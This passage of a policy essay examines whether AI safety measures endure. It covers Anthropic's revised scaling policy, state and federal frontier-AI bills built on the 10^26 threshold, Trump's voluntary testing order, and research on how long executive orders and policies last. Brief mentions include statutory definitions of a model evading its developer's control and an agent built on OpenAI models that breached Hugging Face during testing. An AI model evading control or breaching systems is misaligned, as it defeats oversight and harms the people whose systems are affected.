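Critics replied that Anthropic had encouraged that impression. In LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader recalled Anthropic staff describing the policy as an explicit commitment that others should hold them to. Another quoted an early description of such policies, in which developers would delay their models "if needed". This reader granted that the wording did not clearly promise a unilateral pause, but thought it odd to take it to mean that the company would delay only if its rivals did. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling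 Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic was giving up firm limits and would now release models whenever its own arguments satisfied it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, considered the policy empty from the start. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had "the faintest, tiniest credence" in it. Another commenter asked for better evidence that he had held this view before 2026. If Yudkowsky is right, the change in February removed no real protection, because the pledge would never have stopped anything. But even Zvi acknowledged that Anthropic built stronger safeguards under the policy, so it had some effect.

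Anthropic's pledge lasted about 29 months, roughly twice as long as Executive Order 14110. That comparison overstates its durability, because a promise to pause under certain conditions requires nothing of a company until those conditions arise. The pledge was also easy to revise. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from February 2026 or later. Anthropic (2026) presents revision as a strength, calling its approach to managing risk "iterative". A company does need to correct a policy that it wrote before it understood the systems, but the same freedom lets it remove the parts that have become burdensome.

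### Why such promises lapse

A company keeps a promise that is not legally binding only while doing so suits it. A pledge to pause is easy to make at first, because the dangerous model does not exist yet and the company gains goodwill from governments, customers and its own staff. The pledge becomes harder to keep as the company's models approach the threshold and its rivals keep developing theirs. It is therefore most likely to fail in the situation it is meant for. For example, Anthropic's first reason for changing its policy was that it feared losing ground to competitors that had made no such pledge or would not keep one.

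Anthropic published a new, dated text, but other promises can lapse without any announcement. The companies that never produced a framework missed a deadline without having to withdraw their signatures, and nobody had the power to fine them or make them comply. Voluntary promises can be lost even more easily than a president can cancel an executive order, and outsiders may not notice for some time.

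The latest large promise has the same weakness. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed a White House accord on what he calls "super intelligence" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, all of which had already signed the Seoul commitments. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026). At Seoul, companies promised only to explain how outsiders were involved in checking their work, "if at all". An independent auditor could be an improvement because it might notice a broken promise early, but the companies could still ignore its findings.

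### When a promise becomes law

In 2024, Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments but said that regulation had to accompany them, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. Supporters of voluntary commitments can answer that these helped bring about regulation. Companies try out a procedure, others copy it, and legislators then have something workable to require.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, is the best example of voluntary company commitments reappearing in law. It requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. METR quotes these clauses alongside the companies' own policies, and they closely resemble each other. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, also asks its signatories to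 define measurable levels of risk. According to Zvi, Anthropic claims some of the credit, saying that its policy led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own and that the idea then entered SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The order of events fits this account, but Anthropic has an interest in telling it, and legislators might have written a similar rule without the company's example.

The practice of publishing safety frameworks has also spread without a legal requirement. Magic and Nvidia have both published frameworks, though neither was among the original Seoul signers. All twelve frameworks that METR compared describe some form of accountability and a process for updates.

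But California wrote only part of the promise into law. The developer still chooses its own thresholds, and the clauses that METR quotes do not require it to stop when a model reaches those thresholds. If a company weakens its framework, it then has to comply only with the weaker version. California law now requires the practice of writing and publishing a framework, which makes it much harder to abandon. The pledge to pause, which would have constrained companies most, remained voluntary, and Anthropic dropped it after SB 53 became law.

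## How policy ideas return after the measure is revoked

In Executive Order 14110, Biden used a threshold of 10^26 training operations to decide which developers had to report to the Commerce Department. Trump revoked the order, but the threshold is still in use as a policy template, meaning a definition, threshold or procedure that later measures copy. SB 53, the California law that makes large developers publish safety frameworks, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Government testing of models before release may be another template, since Trump adopted a version of it in June 2026, sixteen months after he revoked Biden's order.

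### How the 10^26 threshold spread

The clearest example of copying is SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September. State senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" at a cost above $100 million. Biden's order contains the same phrase. The bill's definition of a computing cluster also matches the order's, with a network speed of 100 gigabits per second and a capacity of 10^20 operations per second. Two drafters are very unlikely to have chosen all three figures independently, though they might have done so with 10^26 alone.

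Wiener reused the phrase in SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after his veto. New York's legislature had meanwhile passed the RAISE Act with both of SB 1047's thresholds, 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she said that it built on California's new law, and later amendments brought the two closer together. Biden's influence on the New York law was indirect. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

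| Text | What it covers | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Safety protocol, ability to shut the model down, yearly outside audits | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | Models above 10^26 operations; frameworks only from developers with revenue over $500 million | Published framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
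| RAISE Act (New York) | Models above 10^26 operations, from large developers | Published safety protocol, incident reports within 72 hours | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 |
| HB 286 (Utah) | Models above 10^26 operations; heaviest duties at revenue of $500 million or more | Published safety plan, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblowers' right to sue | Died in the state senate in 2026 |
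| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Models above 10^26 operations, counting later substantial modifications | Transparency and incident reports; frameworks and audits for larger developers | Introduced in July 2026; not passed |

Utah's bill, as described in Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), shares California's threshold, $500 million line and 15-day deadline. Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, therefore probably worked from California's SB 53. Illinois's legislature passed a frontier safety bill shortly before a federal draft appeared in June 2026, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) groups Illinois's SB 315 with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as "closely related State frontier-safety statutes". Illinois's drafters likely copied too, but the similarity doesn't show which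 text they used.

The FRONTIER Act's strongest textual link is again to California. According to Trahan's office, the bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could lead to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion or more in damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped someone with a weapon, acted without meaningful oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime, or evaded its developer's or user's control. SB 53 defines the term with nearly the same figures and the same three kinds of incident. Yet in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), the sponsors present a national standard as the solution to a patchwork of state rules and mention neither SB 53 nor Biden. Politicians may have good reason not to say where an idea came from, particularly when it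 came from an order that one party had promised to repeal.

By the time Trump revoked Biden's order, its threshold was already in a California bill that he had no power to cancel. Newsom had vetoed that bill, but Wiener and legislators elsewhere could still use its text. The states attached different requirements to the threshold. Biden's order made developers report to the federal government, while California and New York make them publish their safety procedures and report incidents. Neither state revived the duty to report large computing clusters.

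### Trump's own order on testing

Government testing returned less directly. Under Biden, the AI Safety Institute tested models by voluntary agreement, and it continued to do so after it became CAISI. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners.

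US officials reacted quickly, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with financial executives, and Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, floated a licensing system like the one for new medicines. Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had already invited leading AI executives. Trump cancelled the signing at the last minute, after he and his senior advisers had raised concerns and technology executives had objected.

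Twelve days later Trump signed a text nearly identical to the draft Politico had published on 22 May (Pompilio, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, 2026). The main change was to the time limit. The draft had given the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump settled on 30. He also added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials the lead agencies must consult.

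Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, Federal Register, 2026) sets up the testing. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and then choose those partners together with officials. The 30 days therefore come before a limited release, which may happen well before the public can use the model. Every step is voluntary, and Trump added that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

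Agencies had until 2 July to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and until 1 August to design the benchmark and the voluntary framework. The clearest sign of related activity is a June directive from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) telling civilian agencies to prioritise fixing software flaws according to risk. Trump had asked for such directives within 30 days, but ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* reports the directive without tying it to his order. Progress on testing is much harder to follow because the benchmark is classified and section 3 does not require agencies to publish the framework or name a model that the NSA has designated.

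Even full compliance with the order might change little. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before public release, so CSIS regards the order as largely extending existing practice to more agencies.

### Surviving ideas or stronger models

There are two possible explanations for why a government that revoked its predecessor's AI order later wrote its own. Biden's policies may have left behind drafts, definitions and trained staff that officials used when they needed them. Or models may have become so capable that any government would have wanted to examine them, whatever Biden had done. The earlier order deserves more credit if the first explanation is right. If Mythos would have led to government testing by itself, the order's counterfactual persistence is close to zero here, however much the new policy resembles the old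 one.

Transformer's *Trump’s AI executive order was inevitable* argues for the second account. Opponents of regulation had assumed that models would never become powerful enough to threaten national security, but Mythos turned out to be that powerful. The article concludes that the models' capabilities mattered more than anything the opponents could do, even though they had a sympathetic administration and direct access to the president. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI also dates the shift in Washington to the announcement of Mythos.

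The timing supports them. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to a Utah senator that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill. Less than four months later Trump signed Order 14409. The models had changed in between, but the president and his party were the same, and the AI Safety Institute's staff and methods had been available to him all along. The order's content also supports them. It covers only cyber capabilities, where Mythos had caused alarm, and it relies on a capability benchmark instead of Biden's compute threshold.

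The models' capabilities don't explain why the response took the form it did. Hassett had suggested licensing, and the administration had also considered requiring companies to share their models before release. Trump chose voluntary early access, the option closest to what CAISI was already doing under agreements that its predecessor had begun. An administration without such an institute might have improvised something better or worse, or contacted Anthropic directly. CSIS reports that agencies were already scrambling for access to Mythos, so they would probably have got some kind of look at it anyway. The Biden-era work provided a ready-made procedure and perhaps saved some time, which is useful in an emergency, but it doesn't deserve credit for the policy itself.

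Trump cancelled the order and then revived it within two weeks, so "inevitable" is too strong a word for it. Transformer itself warns that he could change his mind again. CSIS draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same events, concluding that worry about Mythos did very little to change the administration's overall approach. Even if stronger models force governments to regulate, by June 2026 this administration had only asked for 30 days of voluntary access.

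The compute threshold returned in good part because its wording and its supporters outlasted the order. Mythos cannot explain the return, because California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, more than six months before Anthropic announced Mythos, and New York followed in December. Both laws share wording with the order and SB 1047, and Wiener wrote both California bills. He won a seat in Congress in November 2026 and wants federal transparency rules and independently verified safety standards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

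Even so, the order may have contributed little, because the part that legislators demonstrably copied, the compute threshold, was also the easiest to replace. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations for general-purpose models presumed to pose systemic risk. Legislators in Sacramento could have borrowed that figure, or picked their own, and written much the same law. Using Biden's number probably spared them an argument, and it gave developers one threshold to plan for instead of several. Both benefits are worth far less than the duties themselves, for which Wiener, Hochul and their allies had to find the votes.

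### Weaker duties and an ageing number

A supporter of Biden's order might object that little of value has returned at the federal level. Biden's order required developers to report on a range of dangers, while Trump's is voluntary and covers only cyberattacks. Trump's order also uses secret criteria, whereas Biden's threshold was public. Transformer, which welcomes Trump's order, concedes that the order doesn't specify what happens if testers find a model unacceptably dangerous, and expects that biological risks will soon need a similar system.

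Trump went further than Biden in one respect, because officials can examine the model itself, whereas Biden's reporting duty gave them only a company's account of its own tests. Transformer also expects companies to face "immense pressure to comply". If so, it may matter less that compliance is voluntary. But that pressure depends on who applies it, and a company that gives in to one president has no legal duty to do the same for the next.

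Other politicians are already trying to make the June order's procedure binding. On 10 November the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, which would require developers to give the NSA access before release. The review would last 30 days, extendable by another 30, and would also cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The agency and the initial 30-day period match those in Trump's order. A weak measure can evidently serve as a template for a stronger bill, though this one has only reached committee.

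Legislators have kept the compute threshold even though the technology has moved away from the conditions that made it reasonable. The Commerce Department never replaced Biden's stopgap with better criteria. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the large ones it covered, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. Counting training operations also misses what a model gains by computing for longer when it answers, and it underrates efficient models such as DeepSeek's. The threshold still identifies the companies that spend most on training, which may be the best reason to keep it, but each year it becomes a less reliable guide to what a model can do.

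How much harm this does depends on whether anyone can correct the threshold. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology has to review the definitions every year and recommend changes, but the legislature doesn't have to adopt them. The FRONTIER Act, as Trahan's office summarises it, would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "increase" the thresholds by rule. The summary mentions no power to lower them, so Congress would have to amend the act if models below 10^26 became dangerous, which more efficient training makes more likely.

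Other measures of size also have faults. The Democrat Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would cover systems whose training costs more than $100 million in computing at US cloud prices, if an operator also earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. As computing gets cheaper, increasingly strong models could fall below the training threshold. The revenue test has a more immediate weakness. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill might miss the kind of event that prompted it, because the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents in structured testing.

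### The FRONTIER Act up to December 2026

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026, with two more sponsors from each party. It would be the first federal statute to require companies to act on the threshold. The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that would have frozen state AI laws for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Bullock called that draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it worse than nothing as written because it would have overridden so much state law. The sponsors narrowed the preemption of state law over seven weeks of consultation, according to a statement from Trahan's office on Capitol Releases.

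The duties in the July version grow with the size of the developer. Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report on each new one and report critical safety incidents, such as stolen weights or a loss of control. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for a yearly independent audit. A developer above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also keep a licensed outside verifier, with access to its unredacted records at any time. Each violation could cost up to $1 million per day.

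The verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate, which under the bill means that they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This goes well beyond SB 53, which lets the developer set its own thresholds. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend development, deployment or internal use, at first for 45 days on a preliminary finding and then for 90 days at a time on a full one. The developer could challenge the order in court. This power is the closest provision in any of these texts to the pause that Anthropic dropped from its policy, except that a government official would decide when it applies.

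In exchange for all this, section 9(b) would stop states from adding their own requirements for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. States could still regulate the companies and people who use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains. This is a gamble for the template's durability, because the act as introduced would have replaced protection spread across several states with a single federal law. A federal statute is much harder to cancel than an executive order, but several state laws are harder to lose than one federal law because no single legislature can repeal them all.

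Trahan changed her position on this after the midterm elections. On 19 November she released a summary of an updated bill, but not yet the full text, according to Targeted News Service. The new version would set a federal floor, overriding state laws weaker than the act but keeping more protective ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

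His hesitation is understandable, because a single national rulebook was the main thing the bill offered to industry and many Republicans. A federal floor that states could exceed would leave companies watching every state legislature. At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade group, said the goal should be one standard for all 50 states. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. That might satisfy both sides if Congress could agree on which protections are strongest. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia, on the same panel, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government but still plans to reintroduce his own bill in Utah.

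The July bill is unlikely to pass in its present form. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees and had seen no further action by September, though it had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November. If Congress has not passed the bill by 3 January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. From that date, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Lieu, now in the House Democratic leadership, is drafting a testing and auditing bill with its own floor.

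With these majorities, Democrats can pass a bill in the House, but they are four votes short of the 60 usually needed to end debate in the Senate, and Trump can veto any bill that passes both chambers. If every member voted, Democrats would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. Obernolte's support therefore matters more to Trahan than one would expect from the size of her party's new majority.

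## How often executive orders and laws are reversed

Executive Order 14110 lasted less than fifteen months. Political scientists and economists have followed thousands of executive orders and hundreds of state policies over several decades, and most lasted far longer. Premise 1 of the argument is correct that governments can reverse policy gains, but they do so less often than the events of January 2025 might suggest.

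### Executive orders since 1937

The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) shows how easily presidents can reverse each other's orders. In April 1992, George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. The policy then changed each time the White House changed parties: Bill Clinton reversed it in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in 2009.

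To find out which orders are most at risk, Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, studied the orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. She used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. It estimates the hazard rate, the chance per year that an order still in force ends, and it can include orders that were still in force when the data stopped. In the version she used, the hazard rate of an order of age *t* is

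h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline rate at age t, each *x* is a circumstance, and each *b* is its weight, estimated from the data. For example, x₁ could be 1 if the sitting president and the president who issued the order belong to opposing parties, and 0 otherwise. If b₁ were 0.4 (an invented figure), the hazard rate would be about 1.5 times as high under a president from the opposing party.

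Thrower found that presidents are more likely to revoke an order when they disagree politically with the president who issued it. They are less likely to revoke orders issued under divided government, when the other party controlled at least part of Congress. She attributes this to presidents writing more moderate orders when they face a hostile Congress, which gives later presidents less reason to cancel them. Republicans held the House when Biden signed Order 14110, so on this account it should have been less likely than most to be revoked.

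Lowande and Poznansky, in *Executive Action that Lasts*, corrected these data and extended them to the start of 2021. They found that the original omitted 20 revocations and listed the wrong revoking president for 65 orders. In the corrected data, presidents had revoked about 1,600 of roughly 6,500 orders, or about 25%.

Much of that total comes from Order 12553, which Ronald Reagan issued in 1986. It revoked more than 360 earlier orders, about 23% of all revocations in the original data. The White House described them as "obsolete or inactive". Reagan was promoting deregulation and got good press for the record number, but he changed hardly any policy. Excluding Order 12553, presidents revoked about 19% of all orders over more than eighty years.

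The 1986 order also shows why the 75% figure is hard to interpret. Hundreds of orders had stayed on the books long after they stopped having any effect, and nobody knows how many of today's unrevoked orders are in the same condition. The figure measures only whether an order is formally in force, but supporters of a policy also want to know whether it still has an effect.

The more detailed findings about which orders survive are not reliable. When Lowande and Poznansky reran the survival models on the corrected data, most of the main effects could be positive, negative or indistinguishable from zero, depending on which control variables they included. The effect of political disagreement between presidents was the most robust. One likely problem is that the models treat revocations as separate events, although presidents often revoke an order together with all its amendments.

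On average, an order had an 11% chance of being revoked in the presidential term after the one in which it was issued. The chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the opposing party, and about 3 points higher if the order was issued under unified government. So the large majority of orders survive the next term, even after a change of party. But most orders are minor, and a rival party has promised in its election platform to repeal only a few of them, as the Republicans did with Order 14110.

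### Effects that outlast the order

Lowande and Poznansky introduced the idea of outcome immutability. They distinguish a policy, which tells the government what to do in future, from its outcomes, which are what has already happened. A new president can change the policy with a signature. If the outcomes are impractical or very expensive to undo, revoking the policy achieves less, so Lowande and Poznansky expect presidents to do it less often.

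To test this, they sorted the orders by what each one did. An order counted as having immutable outcomes if it released something the government could not get back (for example, by selling land or declassifying documents), physically moved or altered property, or assigned assets or staff to a particular purpose. An order that only asked a commission for recommendations did not count, even if it later led to something permanent. A computer search for phrases in the titles sorted 63% of the orders. The two researchers read the remaining 2,429 themselves, without knowing the date or the president. In a trial on 200 orders, they agreed on 88.5%.

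About 41% of the orders met the definition. Presidents had revoked 21% of these and 30% of the rest, a gap of about 9 percentage points. The gap was 6.6 points when the researchers looked only at the following term and allowed for political circumstances. The orders with immutable outcomes also tended to score higher on an existing measure of significance, so they did not survive simply because they were trivial.

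Military surplus is their clearest example. In 2015 Obama ordered local police forces to return some equipment the federal government had given them, including tracked armoured vehicles and grenade launchers. The police returned it within six months, and the Defense Department scrapped most of it. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but this didn't put any more military equipment into circulation. Obama's order is a failure in the formal count, although it had already done most of what he wanted.

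Immutability can explain only a small part of why orders last, because presidents left alone 70% of the orders whose outcomes they could easily have changed. Advocates would need this protection most after a change of party, which is also where it is least certain. The estimates suggest that immutable outcomes soften the effect of such a change, but they are too imprecise to rule out no difference. A president may revoke an opponent's order for symbolic value, regardless of the practical effect. The researchers also could not observe the outcomes of thousands of orders, so they had to assume that agencies carried them out.

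By these criteria, most of Order 14110 would count as easy to change, since Biden mainly told agencies to write reports, guidance and rules. AI safety policy in general may be hard to protect this way. Lowande and Poznansky found no orders with immutable outcomes in education or social welfare, because presidents control almost no property in those fields. Most AI safety measures likewise try to change what private companies do. Published information, such as a test result, is the nearest equivalent to a scrapped vehicle, since nobody can make it secret again. Computers that the government has bought for academic researchers should also last longer than an instruction to report on training runs.

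### Close referendums and the effect of winning

A count of surviving executive orders can't show whether the same policies would be in place without them. The Stanford economist Zach Freitas-Groff addressed this problem for laws by tracing the history of more than 800 state policies that had gone to close referendums since 1900, according to Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023).

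His method is a regression discontinuity design. He took only referendums that ended within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, usually 50%. A policy that wins 50.5% of the vote and one that wins 49.5% have almost the same support, and small accidents decide which becomes law. On average, then, the two groups should differ in little except the result. The policies that barely failed therefore show what would have happened to the others if they had lost:

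effect of winning after *t* years = share of narrow winners in force − share of narrow losers in force

After 100 years, just under 80% of the policies that barely passed were in force. Just under 40% of those that barely failed were also in force, because many passed at a later attempt. Winning the original vote therefore made a difference of about 40 percentage points. This difference measures counterfactual persistence, and it is the figure to use when comparing a policy campaign with other uses of the money, because the 80% includes policies that would have become law anyway.

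According to Stanford's social science institute, IRISS, policies that narrowly passed were 40 percentage points more likely to be in operation 20, 40 or even 100 years later than those that narrowly failed. This gap held across a wide range of topics. Freitas-Groff found no difference in the gap between policies with large and small budgets, or between policies he judged important and unimportant. The gap grew when he excluded policies that had arguably become obsolete, because states often repeal such laws.

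Most of the losing proposals that later became law did so in the first years or decades after the vote. After that, the gap between the shares of winning and losing proposals in force narrowed much more slowly. If it had shrunk by a constant percentage each year, from 100 points on the day of the vote to 40 after a century, it would be 16 points after two centuries (0.4 × 0.4), but Freitas-Groff expects it to be considerably larger. He estimates that passing a policy keeps it in force for at least 100 extra years on average, whereas charities that evaluate policy campaigns have typically assumed about five.

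The 100-year estimate extrapolates beyond the data and concerns only whether a policy is in force. A law's benefits can fade long before anyone repeals it, and some of the analysts who assumed five years may have been allowing for that. Freitas-Groff himself suggests replacing five years with 50 to 100 in such calculations, which is still at least a tenfold increase.

### Starting a campaign and winning a vote

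The 40-point gap measures the value of winning a vote that is already on the ballot. A funder deciding whether to start a campaign needs a different number, because those who lose a close vote often try again. *Dynamic Regression Discontinuity* (2023) explains that once a place votes a second time, any later difference between winners and losers combines the effects of both votes.

Freitas-Groff removed the later attempts from the comparison using a method that Cellini, Ferreira and Rothstein published in 2010. This raised his estimate for a successful campaign to about 60 points. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that winning adds 60 points compared with never trying, and that a third of the losers win at a later attempt. The losers then gain 20 points on average, which leaves a gap of 40 between the groups. The method assumes that passing a policy has the same effect on the first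 attempt as on any later one, which Freitas-Groff concedes is a fairly strong assumption.

In a later version of the paper, he added a simulation of policies whose votes were not close. For those with more than 55% support, the effect of winning, measured after 100 years, was about a quarter smaller, because popular policies are more likely to pass eventually even if they lose one vote. He found a similar pattern in acts of Congress and in referendums in other countries, although those samples were much smaller and the records ended earlier.

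Policies that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form, and he found something similar for taxes. Winning the first time may therefore affect how strong the eventual law is much more than whether some version passes. California's two AI bills follow this pattern closely. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and taken effect earlier, but the state still got a frontier AI law through SB 53.

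### Why policies last

Statutes are difficult to repeal, which must account for some of why they are reversed less often than executive orders, but it can't explain why presidents leave most orders in place when they could cancel them quickly. Freitas-Groff also found little difference in repeal rates between states that make it easy to put a measure on the ballot and states that make it hard. Repeal was slightly less common where a referendum needed a supermajority, but the data were too noisy to show whether the requirement had an effect.

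In *Persistent unilateral action*, Foster gives another reason why laws might outlast orders, which is a selection effect. A group strong enough to get a law through Congress usually still has its money and allies when the next government takes over, so it can defend what it won. A weaker group has to settle for an order, and it is often still weak when a hostile president arrives. Laws would then last longer because they have stronger supporters, even if they were no harder to repeal.

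He builds a formal model to show how a weak group can escape this trap. Policy is a point on a line, with the existing policy at 0. The group wants to move it into negative numbers. At first the president sympathises with the group but Congress does not. Later, both oppose it. Congress's preferred point is *c*, but lobbying moves it to c + b − a, where *a* is the group's strength and *b* is its opponents'. The president can act alone, but only up to a distance *d* from the existing policy. If lobbying pushes Congress beyond that limit, Congress passes a law. Otherwise the president issues an order.

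The policy then changes the balance of power. It might create profits for one side's supporters, for example, which they can spend on lobbying. The strength of this policy feedback is β. In the simplest version of the model, if x₁ is the policy under the first government, the second government chooses

x₂ = c + b − a + 2βx₁

The policy persists if x₂ is even further left than x₁. The table uses c = 1, b = 2 and d = 0.5 from one of Foster's illustrations, with invented values for the group's strength and the feedback.

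| Group's strength (a) | Feedback (β) | First government | Second government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | President acts alone and moves policy to −0.5 | Policy returns to 0 |
| 3 | 1 | President acts alone and moves policy to −0.5 | Policy moves on to −1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | Congress passes a law at −1 | Policy moves on to −1.2 |

The opposed government completely reverses the order if there is no feedback. When feedback is strong, the order gives the group enough power to win more from its opponents than it got from its allies. The law needs very little feedback to survive, even though the model doesn't make laws harder to cancel than orders.

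Foster's real-world example is cannabis. Under Obama, the Justice Department told prosecutors to mostly leave alone the states that had legalised the drug. Legal businesses grew, paid taxes and hired lobbyists. Attorney General Jeff Sessions withdrew the instructions in January 2018. In response, Cory Gardner, a Republican senator from Colorado who had opposed legalisation in 2012, blocked 20 nominees to the department for three months, until he received a promise that it would not interfere with his state's industry. Two years after the withdrawal, the department had apparently not resumed enforcement.

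A model and a case can show that policies sometimes create their own support, but not how often. In the referendums he studied, Freitas-Groff found no evidence that this happens over time, or that voters change their minds after a policy passes. Such feedback therefore does not seem to be the usual reason state policies last. It may matter more for executive action, where a hostile president can attack a policy within a few years and its support needs to grow quickly.

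Freitas-Groff's explanation is that people stop paying attention. A policy tends to reach the ballot when interest in it is unusually high, and interest later falls back to normal. Few people then care enough to sponsor a repeal or revive a failed proposal, so policies that passed stay in force and those that failed don't return. He found less persistence among policies that were likely to keep attracting interest, as we would expect if this explanation is right.

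Of the four causes, the evidence favours fading attention as the usual one. It also fits the executive orders, most of which survive without legal protection or irreversible outcomes. But it can't fully explain their survival, because some last because later presidents agree with them and others because they have nothing left to do. Irreversible outcomes have a modest measured effect. Organised supporters probably matter most for the minority of policies that opponents try to reverse.

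### Whether AI policy is a typical case

If policies last because people forget about them, AI policies are less likely to last than most. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of the voters in a November 2026 NBC exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Where interest stays high, opponents keep trying to repeal the laws that passed and supporters keep trying to revive the ones that failed, so the first outcome matters less.

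Freitas-Groff measured something close to this and found that policies were less likely to last if they had more news coverage before the election season or directly affected more people, though the difference was not dramatic. Based on his evidence, prominence should reduce the 40 points somewhat but not come close to eliminating them.

The exit poll is also a rough guide to what voters think of any particular rule. It covers AI as a whole and combines it with data centers, so some voters may have been thinking of electricity bills or jobs. Hardly any will have heard of the threshold of 10^26 operations. A technical provision can benefit from going unnoticed by voters, even while AI is in the news. The budget office under Trump kept most of Biden's requirements for how federal agencies use AI, and probably few voters noticed. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that NIST's AI Risk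 Management Framework, a voluntary guide published before Biden's order, also remained in effect after the order was revoked.

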